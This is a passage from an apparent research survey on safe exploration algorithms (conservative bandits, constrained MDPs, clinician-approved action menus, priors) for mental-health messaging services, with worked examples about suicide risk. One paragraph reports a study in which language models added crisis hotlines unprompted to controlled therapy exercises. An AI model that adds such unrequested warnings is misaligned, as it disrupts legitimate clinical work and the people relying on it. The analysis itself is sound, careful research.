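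Wu and colleagues prove that, without context, the reward lost to caution must grow in the worst case at least in proportion to $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ for any algorithm, where $K$ is the number of new actions and $\mu_0$ is the baseline's average reward. A service that tests six new messages instead of one should expect to lose roughly six times as much reward to caution.

The loss from exploring cautiously can be large relative to a whole programme even if it doesn't grow over time. In Kazerouni and colleagues' simulation, CLUCB never broke the constraint, whereas unconstrained UCB broke it in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. CLUCB followed the baseline for an initial stretch and then drew closer to unconstrained UCB over 40,000 decisions, far more than the 60 that a StayWell user supplied.

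Some of the extra regret caused by the safety constraint is avoidable. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated an idealised Conservative UCB that could check the constraint against the true average rewards. Its regret was almost the same as plain UCB's, so nearly all of the extra regret came from loose worst-case estimates. Their own algorithm tightens these estimates by adding up the rewards it has received and subtracting an allowance for chance. It also looks for the most promising action that passes the check before falling back on the baseline. With ten actions, a million decisions and α = 0.05, the two changes together cut regret by more than 51% in the least favourable of 70 simulated problems.

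The same paper studies a looser constraint that applies only at checkpoints, for example every few days, so the algorithm can explore more and recover before the next check. That suits a manager who reads a weekly revenue report, but in a support service it would allow poor results for some people on Tuesday as long as better results for others made up for them by Friday.

### Who carries the loss

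The sum in the constraint makes sense for a website because one customer's money can replace another's. In the support service, nine people get the standard message and do as well as they would have done anyway. The tenth gets a message that may not help at all, and the constraint still holds exactly, because nine times 0.60 equals ten times 0.54. The nine people's good outcomes offset the tenth person's harm in the sum, but they don't help that person.

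This calculation scores a message as zero whether it merely failed to help or drove the user to despair. Suppose the designer instead scores a crisis as −20, as in the previous section, and treats that as the worst case. A trial then uses up 20.54, so 343 standard messages have to come before it, and only two of the first 1,000 users get the new message.

But the theorems assume expected rewards between 0 and 1. To use them, the designer has to rescale so that a crisis counts as 0 and being helped counts as 1. On the new scale the standard message is worth about 0.98, and the ratio is nine to one again. The constraint would now allow a message that caused a crisis in every recipient, as long as nine people got the standard message for each person who got the harmful one. The guarantee changes even though the outcomes and their relative weights haven't, because α is a percentage and the loss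 it allows depends on where zero is set. It seems safer to state the tolerable loss directly, as a number of extra crises per 1,000 users, and to work out α from that.

A constraint on total reward can also be met while one group does worse. In the simulation by Kumar and colleagues, adding a rationale to every message raised the average reward but made low-mood users worse off. If the baseline leaves the rationale out, always including it satisfies the constraint at any α. One fix is to keep a separate budget for each risk state, so that low-mood users' results count only toward the budget for trials on low-mood users. This slows learning in small groups. With α = 0.1, a group of 50 people allows about five trials.

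A message that harms a few users can also pass the check. If the reward is only 1 or 0, conservative exploration, like UCB1, would eventually send nearly everyone the message that sets off a crisis in one user in 200.

The cumulative guarantee has a reasonable defence. Someone has to be the first to receive any new message, and the constraint keeps the total loss from trying new messages small. If the service also chose the trial users by lot, everyone would start with the same nine-in-ten chance of the standard message. But in Conservative UCB as written, arrival order decides who is user 10. Even a lottery would only equalise users' chances before the draw, and wouldn't help someone who then received a bad message.

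### Holding every decision to the standard

A stricter requirement applies the constraint to each decision separately. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) requires the expected reward of every action to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) motivates this requirement with recommender systems, where even one suggestion that a user would extremely dislike may be worth avoiding.

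In the invented service, this rule stops all exploration, as pessimism under uncertainty did. The service may send the new message only if its worst case is at least 0.54, but its worst case is 0 until someone has received it.

The published methods make exploration possible by adding assumptions. Most use linear models, in which a result for one action is also evidence about actions with similar features. A message that differs from the standard one only in its last line could then have a worst case above 0.54 from the start. This helps only if messages with similar wording have similar effects, and the system still can't try the least familiar messages.

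A system can also meet the standard by randomising. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) starts from one action known to be safe, and one version applies the limit to the average over the algorithm's random choice. By that standard, the invented service could send each user the new message with a probability of 10%, because 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54. This keeps the nine-to-one ratio, but gives every user the same chance of receiving the new message.

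A service that contacts people daily could instead keep a budget for each user. Over 60 days with α = 0.1, a user would get the standard message on about 54 days and something new on about six. If the service tested six kinds of tip, she would get each one about once, which is far too few trials to show what works for her. The service could still pool results across users, and 1,000 users would supply about 6,000 trials.

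Guaranteeing each user care that is at least as good overall as existing care seems fairest for small harms, since the same person bears the harm and gets the benefit, and a better day can make up for a slightly worse one. It doesn't work for a suicide attempt, which no number of good days offsets. It also leaves no room for exploration in a service that each person uses once, because a guarantee for each user is then the same as a guarantee for each decision.

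All of these constraints limit average effects. A message can pass a per-decision test and still go badly for the person who receives it.

### When the baseline cannot repair the damage

Conservative bandit algorithms assume that returning to the baseline always helps, so each standard message adds 0.06 to the budget whatever the user received before. Garcelon and colleagues show why this assumption can fail in reinforcement learning, where actions affect later situations. An action that looks safe as a single step can lead to states where it is hard to recover good performance even with the baseline policy.

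Suppose a service's daily check-in works because people read it. On day 10 the system tries a confronting exercise, and the user mutes the app. On day 11 the system goes back to the standard message, but she never opens it. The fair comparison is with the state she would have been in on day 11 without the exercise, when she would still have been reading the check-ins. The system can't return her to that state by sending any message, because she no longer reads them.

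Their CUCRL2 algorithm tries to take this into account. It builds a range of plausible models of how states change and the reward for each action, then picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model. Each policy has to run for a whole stretch of decisions, so CUCRL2 can't switch back to the baseline at every step. Before running the new policy, it computes the lowest plausible total reward for all the policies so far, including the new one, and allows for the time the new one may take to settle down. If that total is too low to meet the constraint, CUCRL2 runs the baseline for that stretch instead. In a simulated stock-control problem, it always met the constraint, while the unconstrained version often broke it.

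The proof assumes ergodicity, which here means that the system will eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. In their work on agents that destroy themselves, Cohen and colleagues dropped a weaker assumption, that some way back always exists. Ergodicity fails if a user dies or leaves for good. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a system that runs indefinitely could do without it. Even with ergodicity, the number of baseline steps can grow with the square root of the running time, whereas CLUCB needs only a fixed number.

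The mathematics is much simpler if learning is divided into episodes of fixed length that all start from the same state. A mental-health service could treat each user's 60 days as one episode, and the algorithm would then need the baseline in only a logarithmic number of episodes. But each new episode starts with a different user, so the reset does nothing for the user who muted the app. The constraint also applies to the sum of all users' results, so good results for others can offset her poor one.

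### Checking a policy against past records

A system can also use its past records, rather than daily trials, to estimate whether a policy would meet the constraint. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for this, COPTIMIST, which reweights the records according to how likely the proposed policy would have been to produce them. If the lowest plausible estimate meets the constraint, the system runs the proposed policy for one episode. Otherwise, it runs the baseline policy for that episode.

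Suppose the records come from a service like StayWell's random arm, which chose each of seven options with equal probability, and the proposed policy would send an exercise tip half the time. Each recorded day with an exercise tip then counts 3.5 times. These weights multiply across days, so a record of ten exercise tips in a row would count about 276,000 times, and a single unusual user could determine the estimate. COPTIMIST caps the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

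The method needs overlap, meaning that the old policies must have had a reasonable chance of doing what the new one would do. Records can therefore show whether existing messages would work better at other times or in another order. They contain no data on messages that nobody has received, so the service still has to try a new message on someone.

All the tests so far are simulations, such as a small grid with a trap and a car that has to climb a hill. COPTIMIST met the constraint in both. For the car, however, Daoudi and colleagues capped the uncertainty allowance by hand, because the theoretical one made the algorithm too cautious to learn in reasonable time. They also set α at 0.5 in that test, which would let a support service lose half its benefit. A version for neural networks tends to overestimate how well policies perform, so they aimed for a stricter constraint than the one they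 wanted to meet. With one such algorithm they report safe behaviour most of the time, which may be acceptable for a simulated robot but not for vulnerable users.

### What the designer has to know beforehand

The constraint compares the learner with the baseline, so it requires knowing how well the baseline performs. Kazerouni and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because a company usually has plenty of data on its current strategy. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) still assumes that the baseline's action and reward are known in every round.

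Support services are often less well informed. Their results may come from an earlier group of users who were less ill, or from before people got used to the messages. If the service in the example believes that its standard message helps 50% of the time when it really helps 60%, a 10% allowance sets the floor at 45%, a quarter below the true figure. Performance could fall to that floor without being recorded as a violation of the constraint.

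Algorithms can also learn the baseline's value while they run. They then compare the lowest plausible result of the new actions with the highest plausible result of the baseline. Wu and colleagues and Kazerouni and colleagues prove that regret still grows at the same rate, although the algorithm is more cautious early on. The proofs assume that rewards stay fixed, so messages that become less effective with repetition would still mislead the algorithm.

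The user's state may be unknown too. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts CLUCB to cases in which the learner has only a forecast of the context. The paper's application is farming, where farmers choose seed before they know the weather. Between check-ins, a support service can likewise only guess how someone is doing. The algorithm judges each action by its average reward over the possible contexts. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a user is suicidal, and a message helps 65% of people who are not suicidal and nobody who is. Its average is about 62%, so it would pass as better than a standard message with a lower average, even though the forecast included the chance that the user is suicidal.

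Finally, the check works only if the system receives the rewards. Suppose 100 people receive the 40% message, the 40 it helps all say so, and only 20 of the other 60 reply. A system that ignores missing replies records 40 successes out of 60, or 67%. The new message then appears to beat the standard one, so neither the constraint nor the UCB rule would stop the system from sending it. Counting missing replies as failures would restore the 40%. It would also lower the scores of messages that people liked but didn't rate, though that is probably the safer error.

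### When the alternative is no care

A designer has to choose the baseline, which could be what the service sends now or what its users would get elsewhere. If the current messages help 30% of people and a local clinic helps 60%, a service that measures itself against its own messages with α = 0.1 only has to help 27%. The mathematics works equally well for both baselines and gives no reason to prefer either.

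For many users, no clinic is available and the realistic alternative is no care. Suppose 20% of people improve without any message, and 40% would improve with a new one. With no care as the baseline and α = 0.1, the nine-to-one rule again applies, so nine users get no message for each one who does. In a typical run, about 410 people go without a message before the service has enough evidence to send it to everyone. About 318 of the first 1,000 users improve, compared with 400 if all of them had received the message from the start. The rule limits how many people receive a message that might be worse than nothing, but it leaves most early users without care.

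A low baseline also raises the theoretical penalty for caution. Each baseline decision adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, so when $\mu_0$ is small the budget fills slowly, and the worst-case penalty that Wu and colleagues derive grows in proportion to $1/\mu_0$. If the designer gives no care a score of exactly 0, every total of zero or more satisfies the constraint, so it no longer limits what the algorithm may try on any user.

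One option is a fixed floor, since Garcelon and colleagues note in their paper on improved algorithms that a baseline can be a set value instead of a policy. A service could require, for example, that no more than two users in 100 end up worse than they would have been without it. This would include deterioration in the constraint, which a constraint based on a percentage of benefit does not. But the service would still have to know how its users would have fared on their own, and the only direct evidence comes from people who went without care.

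## Which actions should be barred from exploration when a user is at risk?

Conservative exploration limits how much reward the algorithm may lose, so it allows any message for any user as long as the total reward so far can offset a bad result. A service can instead bar some messages for some users, whatever the total. Clinicians can approve a fixed menu of actions, and the service can shrink that menu as a user's risk rises. A third method, the constrained Markov decision process, counts harm separately from reward and caps it.

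### Menus that clinicians approve

StayWell's algorithm could pick only from tips that people had written in advance. Oralytics, a trial that encouraged people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, gave its algorithm even less freedom. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that the algorithm decided only whether to send a prompt before each morning and evening brushing. Another program then drew the prompt at random from three categories. With a fixed set of messages, exploration can't produce one that nobody has read beforehand.

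A set of allowed actions can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. In *DeepSAGE*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) built a counselling chatbot in which a learned policy picks one of seven therapeutic intentions at each turn, such as offering support or identifying feelings, and a language model writes the reply. They chose these seven because therapists use them most often. They trained and evaluated the system on simulated clients with anxiety or depression, then gave it high-risk messages about self-harm, abuse, psychosis-like beliefs and panic.

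For every one of these messages, the policy chose "identify maladaptive cognitions", which means looking for the distorted thought behind the distress. One message came from a client who was scared to go home after a partner shoved them, and that fear is not a distortion. Zhang and colleagues explain that this was the closest action available because the policy had no crisis response to choose from, and they recommend adding referral to crisis services and escalation to a human. The policy may also have barely distinguished between the messages, since it chose the same action for all of them.

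Clinicians have to approve a message for a particular situation, because a phrase that is benign in one may be wrong in another. In prolonged exposure, trauma patients deliberately revisit a memory and have to learn that they can survive the distress without anyone soothing it. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) classes "you are safe" as benign in ordinary conversation but a breach of protocol in this treatment, and found the phrase in 34–42% of the replies that three language models gave in such exercises.

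### Menus that shrink as risk rises

The service can do this by giving each risk state its own list of permitted actions. If $A(s)$ is the list for state $s$, the rule is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=0\quad\text{for every } a\notin A(s)$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$. The filter runs before the algorithm chooses, so neither an optimism bonus nor a lucky early result can bring a barred message back. Trella and colleagues mention the same principle for trials in which an action may have side effects, such as giving a drug.

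Consider another invented service, which sends one message a day. Its clinicians might draw up this table:

| Message type | Calm | Distressed | Suicidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise tip | Randomise | Randomise | Bar |
| Breathing exercise | Randomise | Randomise | Bar |
| Exercise that challenges a hopeless thought | Randomise | Bar | Bar |
| Contact with a person | Keep available, don't randomise | Offer with every message | Start at once, with a fixed crisis message |

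Thompson sampling needs little change to follow the table. For a distressed user, it draws values only for the exercise tip and the breathing exercise, and for a suicidal user it draws none. The breathing exercise is barred for suicidal users because it would replace the crisis response, not because it is dangerous. Another clinical team might also bar the exercise tip for distressed users, since those who can't manage it might blame themselves.

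The fixed crisis message could open the user's safety plan, a set of steps the user has worked out with a practitioner for an emotional crisis. *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People*, the protocol of an Irish trial, describes safety planning as recommended best practice when people at risk of suicide come to health services.

*Copewell* (2026) describes a wellness system with a similar override. It monitors all conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or danger to others. When it detects one, it bypasses its normal routing and gives a tightly constrained response that lists crisis services in the user's country, using a directory that covers more than 50 countries. This is a referral, so the user still has to contact the service. In a handover, a staff member takes responsibility for contacting the user, which only works if someone is on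 duty.

A handover also needs a rule for when the algorithm may start choosing again. If the service recalculates the risk state every morning, someone who was suicidal on Monday night and rates her mood 6 on Tuesday goes back to the full menu of actions. Since suicidal thoughts can change within hours, it seems safer to restrict the menu after a single warning sign and restore it only when a clinician agrees.

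Some designers use a penalty instead of a bar. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) penalises every action except the crisis response when the user is at high risk. The policy then chooses the crisis response with probability

$$\pi(a_{\text{safe}}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-\Delta Q_j/\tau}}$$

where $\Delta Q_j$ is how much more the crisis response is worth than action $j$ in the algorithm's estimates, and $\tau$ sets how randomly the policy chooses. With three other actions, $\tau=1$ and a difference of 5, about 2% of high-risk users get something other than the crisis response. A difference of 10 reduces that to about one in 7,300. The probability reaches 1 only as the penalty grows without limit, whereas a hard bar needs no tuning at all.

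### A separate limit on harm

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of full reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each action in each state. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose using one for mental-health support:

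$$\text{choose }\pi\text{ to maximise }\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots\right]\quad\text{while}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[C_0+\gamma C_1+\gamma^2 C_2+\cdots\right]\le d$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at decision $t$, mainly engagement, $C_t$ is the cost of emotional or ethical violations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes under the policy $\pi$. The cap $d$ is the highest average total cost the designer will accept, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Keeping harm out of the reward improves on a cumulative baseline guarantee, because more engagement doesn't raise the amount of harm allowed. The cost also adds up over time, so the model can represent damage that builds gradually.

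Keerthana and Gupta describe their limits as "hard", but the formula caps an average. Their paper sketches a toy model in which the user is in a neutral or an emotional state and the system can engage the user or hold back. Suppose users are in the emotional state at 20% of decisions whatever the system does, and that engaging them in that state earns a reward but causes 1 unit of harm. If the cap is 0.05 units per decision and there is no discounting, the best permitted policy always engages neutral users and engages emotional ones 25% of the time. This uses the whole harm allowance, because engaging emotional users less often would reduce the reward. A hard bar would never let the system engage users in the emotional state.

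Discounting can also understate delayed harm. With $\gamma=0.9$ and one decision a day, a suicide attempt 30 days from now counts about 4% as much as one today. A service with a fixed 60-day programme could avoid this by not discounting harm. It would also need separate caps for different kinds of harm, since a single cap allows more dangerous messages as long as there are fewer tactless ones.

The usual learning method applies a penalty, $\lambda$, to each unit of harm. After each batch of data, the algorithm raises the penalty if the estimated harm was above the cap, $d$, and lowers it if the harm was below. If the penalty starts too low, some users have to suffer more harm than the cap allows before it rises. When harms are rare, the algorithm could also lower the penalty after any batch that happened to contain no crisis.

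Keerthana and Gupta report no tests on people, logged data or simulated users. They describe a simulation that others could run and acknowledge that safe exploration is still hard to guarantee.

### Counting the people who end up worse off

An average cost can also hide who was harmed. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines an action as harmful to a person if it leaves that person worse off than a chosen reference action would have. In the paper's example, four patients receive surgery or medication at each of two steps. Giving everyone surgery both times yields the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Using medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter.

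Their method subtracts a penalty from each action's outcome, equal to the estimated harm rate times a number β that the designer picks. The difficulty is estimating that rate, because nobody can observe how the same person would have felt at the same moment after the other action. Li and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

$$\mathrm{HR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_{a'}-r_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right)$$

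where $r_a$ and $r_{a'}$ are the average outcomes of the action and the reference, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$ are their spreads, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The correlation ρ describes how closely a person's outcome under one action matches their outcome under the other, and no amount of data can reveal it.

This matters a lot for small effects, such as those of text messages. Suppose a tip raises mood by 0.5 points on average compared with no message, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2 with or without the tip. The tip leaves 43% of people worse off if ρ is 0, 29% if ρ is 0.9, and no one if ρ is 1. The same data are consistent with all three values of ρ.

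Li and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on HIV records that they call real-world, although the dataset contains 8,916 synthetic patients. On the HIV data, a policy that ignored harm had a harm rate of 0.268 and an outcome score of 6.063. The harm-aware policies had harm rates between 0.065 and 0.130 and outcome scores 6–19% lower. These harm rates are estimates based on the formula. The formula makes the rate depend on ρ, but the paper reports identical rates for its comparison policies at every value of ρ tested, so the results don't show how much the assumption matters.

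The definition is useful for spotting a message that helps on average but hurts many individuals. However, it would count a user as harmed if her mood rose by one point when it could have risen by two, and as unharmed if she would have attempted suicide under either action. A variant in the paper's supplement addresses the first problem by weighing the size of the loss. The method also learns from existing records and trades harm against benefit, so it doesn't bar any actions during live exploration.

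### Adding a new message

A service with a fixed menu of actions eventually needs to add new ones, for which it has no data. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for recommendation services. Its first method, Safe OPG, uses past records to check whether a new policy meets a threshold, such as 95% of the existing policy's performance, much as COPTIMIST does. In a test with 800 existing films, 200 new ones and simulated viewers based on real ratings, Safe OPG's policies never fell below the threshold, but they hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the existing policy was far worse than choosing at random.

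The second method, DEPSUE, releases a few policies one after another and allows later ones more freedom if earlier ones did well. Suppose the existing messages help 60% of users, which puts the threshold at 57%. If the first new policy helps 63%, the second only has to help 51% for the average to be 57%. Users who receive the second policy therefore bear a risk that is allowed only because the first group did well.

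Kiyohara and colleagues tested DEPSUE on the film data and on a set of documents and labels that they converted into a bandit problem. Neither test involved live users. On the documents, two unconstrained methods fell below the threshold in all 30 runs at every setting. DEPSUE with five releases never fell below the threshold when the existing policy was poor, and it chose new actions 10.8% of the time. When the existing policy was nearly optimal, DEPSUE fell below the threshold in 2 of 30 runs, even though it chose new actions only 2.4% of the time.

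In that last setting, a much simpler rule tried more new actions, performed slightly better overall and had no violations. It followed the existing policy 95% of the time and otherwise picked a new action at random. For a support service whose standard messages already work well, a small fixed share of new messages may be enough.

In a support service, these methods would have to choose only from the actions the table permits, because the threshold protects only the average user. Clinicians could approve a new message for calm users first and review the replies before the next release. Good results among calm users wouldn't show that the message is safe for distressed ones, so moving it into the next column would need a separate decision.

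### When the system misreads the state

The table protects people only if the service puts them in the right column. Suppose it correctly identifies four out of five suicidal users and classes the rest as calm. If it sends calm users the three randomised messages equally often, about one suicidal user in 15 gets the exercise that challenges a hopeless thought, even though the table bars it for them. One in five gets a routine message and no crisis response. The algorithm records each of these cases as a calm day on which a message didn't work.

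With these numbers, detecting high-risk users matters more than choosing between a bar and a penalty. The penalty in the earlier example let through about 2% of identified high-risk users, while misclassification lets through 20%.

The service also needs a rule for choosing actions when the user's state is unknown. In Oralytics, if any step in choosing an action failed, the system fell back on a schedule that sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. This kept the trial running, and an unwanted reminder to brush does little harm. In a mental-health service, the same fallback would randomise messages when the user's condition was unknown. A safer default would be to allow only the actions permitted in the most dangerous state that the last available data can't rule out. The service would then treat silence after a very low mood rating as a warning sign.

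Treating more people as suicidal reduces missed crises, but the crisis response can also do harm. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* reports 274 flagged cases in which language models inappropriately added crisis hotlines or emergency services to controlled therapy exercises. Gemini accounted for 139 of these and Sonnet for only 2, so better training can probably prevent most of them.

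Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, object to fixed referrals even when the crisis is real. They argue that a teenager who talks about distress for the first time and gets a templated reply with a hotline number may feel dismissed and stop seeking help. They want chatbots to ask directly about risk, keep supporting the user before and during a referral, and help with the next step, for example by practising a call to a crisis line.

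Their paper is a commentary without outcome data, and several of its authors work or worked for Microsoft, which develops such chatbots. They cite a survey in which most US adults who had used a chatbot in a crisis wanted as much help as possible, including referrals. So their objection is to a referral that ends the conversation. A service can address this without letting the algorithm experiment if clinicians write a crisis response that keeps the conversation going until a person takes over.

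### Too little data on people in crisis

Suppose the invented service sends 1,000 messages in a day, 900 to calm users, 80 to distressed users and 20 to suicidal ones. Under the table's rules, each of the three randomised messages goes to about 300 calm users, and the exercise tip and the breathing exercise each go to about 40 distressed users. Suicidal users receive no randomised messages, so the service learns nothing about which response works best for them, although they have the most to gain from better care. Excluding them from the service altogether would also leave that question unanswered.

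Evidence from elsewhere doesn't fill this gap. *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research*, a systematic review, reports that evidence on in-the-moment support for suicide prevention is scarce. It cites an earlier review in which many of the available programmes had not been clinically tested, although the 10 studies that had tested a programme reported good effectiveness and feasibility.

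Oralytics kept its probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1, partly so that researchers could estimate the prompts' effects afterwards. Barring a message when users are distressed sets that probability to 0, so the service collects no data on how the message affects them in that state. If the algorithm pools results across states, it may still produce an estimate for distressed users, but that estimate would be based entirely on data from calm users and wouldn't justify lifting the bar.

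A service can still compare responses for people at high risk if every option is acceptable care. The Irish trial plans to assign 80 patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour to a safety-planning app or a paper safety plan, so everyone will get a plan as well as their usual treatment. The service in the table could likewise randomise between two crisis messages that clinicians consider equally good, while still connecting every suicidal user to a person.

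For less acute states, researchers can randomise the same person repeatedly, which lets them test whether an exercise works differently when symptoms are worse. *Optimizing an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Microintervention Via a Mobile App* describes such trials for people with bipolar disorder and for distressed students. The results would give clinicians direct evidence on which messages belong in the "distressed" column.

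### Safe once, harmful when repeated

Clinicians approve messages one at a time, so they may miss harm that comes from the sequence. Asking a user about hopelessness once may be harmless, but asking every morning could keep them thinking about it. If the system chooses one of three permitted messages each day, there are 2,187 possible sequences in a week, too many for a clinical team to review.

Oralytics dealt with repetition by giving its algorithm the number of recent prompts and subtracting a penalty from the reward when a prompt followed too many others. The penalty could apply sooner to people who were already brushing well. Staff checked daily whether anyone had received too many or too few prompts. These measures address the number of prompts, which is probably the main concern with toothbrushing, but in mental health the content matters too.

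The invented service could include recent messages in the risk state. For example, after a user receives the exercise that challenges a hopeless thought, the menu could leave it out for the next three days, even if she is calm. The clinicians would have to approve a handful of spacing rules instead of thousands of sequences. They would still be guessing how long the gap should be, unless the service randomised it among calm users.

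## Can clinical knowledge replace some of the exploration?

Besides helping to decide which messages the algorithm can choose from, a clinician's guess about a message can give the algorithm a starting estimate before the first user arrives. Designers call this a warm start. Starting estimates can also come from earlier trials, simulated users or language models. In Thompson sampling, they usually take the form of a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rewards, set before the algorithm has data from its own users.

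### What a prior changes

In the invented service, the standard message helps 60% of users and the new one helps 40%. Thompson sampling with the uniform prior Beta(1,1) gives the first user the new message with probability 0.40.

Now suppose the clinicians expect the new message to help about 40% of people and are fairly sure that the true figure lies between 20% and 62%. The distribution Beta(8,12) expresses this belief. As a prior, it carries the same weight as 20 earlier observations, 8 successes and 12 failures. A draw from it exceeds 60% only about 3.5% of the time, so the first user gets the new message with that probability.

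Other clinicians might be just as confident but wrong. If they expect the new message to help 80% of people, the matching prior is Beta(16,4), which is also worth 20 observations. The first user then gets the new message with probability 0.98. If it helps 4 of its first 10 recipients, the belief becomes Beta(20,10), and the next user still gets it with probability 0.79. Even if it helps only 8 of the first 20, the next user gets it with probability of about 0.5.

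| Prior for the new message | Chance that the first user gets it | Chance after 4 successes in 10 trials | Users of the first 1,000 who get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), no clinical knowledge | 0.40 | 0.10 | about 35 |
| Beta(8,12), clinicians right | 0.035 | 0.01 | about 15 |
| Beta(16,4), clinicians wrong | 0.98 | 0.79 | about 75 |

As before, the last column shows a typical run. With the wrong prior, about twice as many people receive the worse message as with no prior knowledge.

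A pessimistic prior can be wrong too. If the new message really helps 80% of people and the service starts with a Beta(8,12) prior, about 150 of the first 1,000 users get the standard message instead, compared with fewer than 10 under the uniform prior. The service then helps about 28 fewer people. When the pessimistic prior is right, it spares about 20 people the worse message, so about four more people are helped. If these were the only two possibilities, the clinicians would have to be right more than seven times out of eight for the pessimistic prior to help more people on average. This calculation would change if the worse message could injure people rather than just fail to help them.

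### How much the prior should weigh

Let the prior have an average of $m$ and be worth $w$ observations. If $m$ is above 0.6 and the new message really helps 40%, the algorithm's average estimate falls to the standard message's 60% only after

$$n=\frac{w\,(m-0.6)}{0.6-0.4}$$

people have received the new message. For Beta(16,4) that is 20 people. If the 80% comes from an earlier trial with 200 participants and the designer gives each of them full weight, it is 200. A sensible way to choose the weight is therefore to ask how many users the service is prepared to expose before their results overrule the prior. The designer can then keep the earlier trial's average and count each of its participants as a fraction of a person. At a tenth each, the 200 participants are worth 20 observations.

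Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial, started with a prior that was close to neutral about the effect of prompts. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) lists five numbers for how a prompt changes brushing, and all but one have a prior average of zero. The exception concerns people's use of the app on the previous day. Based on the listed spreads, the prior on the basic effect of a prompt carried as much weight as data from roughly 54 decisions, assuming that the system sent prompts half the time.

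A designer who doesn't know whether to trust the clinicians can blend two priors. Suppose the algorithm puts half the weight on the wrong Beta(16,4) and half on the uniform prior. Four successes in 10 trials are more than five times as likely under the uniform prior, so its weight rises to about 85%. The next user then gets the new message with probability 0.20, instead of 0.79 under Beta(16,4) alone. But blending also weakens good advice. Mixing the correct Beta(8,12) with the uniform prior raises the first user's chance of getting the worse message from 0.035 to 0.22. That increase seems acceptable if the message merely disappoints people, but if it might harm them, it would be better to find out first how reliable the clinicians' estimates are.

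### What the theory promises about a wrong prior

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that for any prior the average regret of Thompson sampling is at most $14\sqrt{nK}$, with $n$ decisions and $K$ actions. This average weights each situation by its probability under the prior, so the bound assumes the prior is right and doesn't protect against a bad one. The bound is also loose. For 1,000 users and two messages, it allows a loss of 626 successes. If the messages succeed 60% and 40% of the time, always sending the worse one would lose only 200.

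Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, dropped the averaging and asked how the algorithm does in one particular world. They studied two actions and two possible accounts of the rewards, where the prior gives the true account a probability of $p$. Over $T$ decisions, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{T/p}\;\text{ when } p \text{ is small,}\qquad \sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\;\text{ when } p \text{ is close to 1.}$$

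Cutting the prior probability of the truth by a factor of 100 thus makes the worst-case regret about ten times as large. Liu and Li also proved that regret can grow this fast, but their lower bound is tiny, at little more than one lost success over 1,000 decisions when $p=0.01$. The theorem is therefore more informative about how regret scales than about how large it is.

Thompson sampling can explore too little. If the prior wrongly rates a message as poor, the algorithm seldom sends it often enough to correct the error. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an extreme example with $T$ users. The safe options succeed half the time and a risky option succeeds three quarters of the time, but the prior gives only a $1/T^2$ probability that the risky option is that good. With 1,000 users, that is one in a million. The algorithm then has roughly a 1 in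 1,000 chance of ever trying the risky option, and if it never does, the service misses 250 successes. Having more users wouldn't help if the prior probability were correspondingly smaller. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that the usual guarantees exclude such cases by assuming a diffuse prior, which gives every option a fair chance of being best.

Small errors do less harm, but the proven limit on that harm isn't very useful here. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) bounds the extra loss by

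$$2H^2\cdot \mathrm{TV}\cdot B$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions, $B$ is the largest possible gap between two actions' average rewards, and TV is the greatest difference between the probabilities that the right and wrong priors give to any event. With $H=1{,}000$ and $B=1$, two priors that differ by only 0.0001 could still cost 200 successes according to this formula. No group of clinicians could specify a prior that precisely. The Beta calculations above are a better guide for a service of this size, because they show what a particular mistake would do.

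### Asking clinicians

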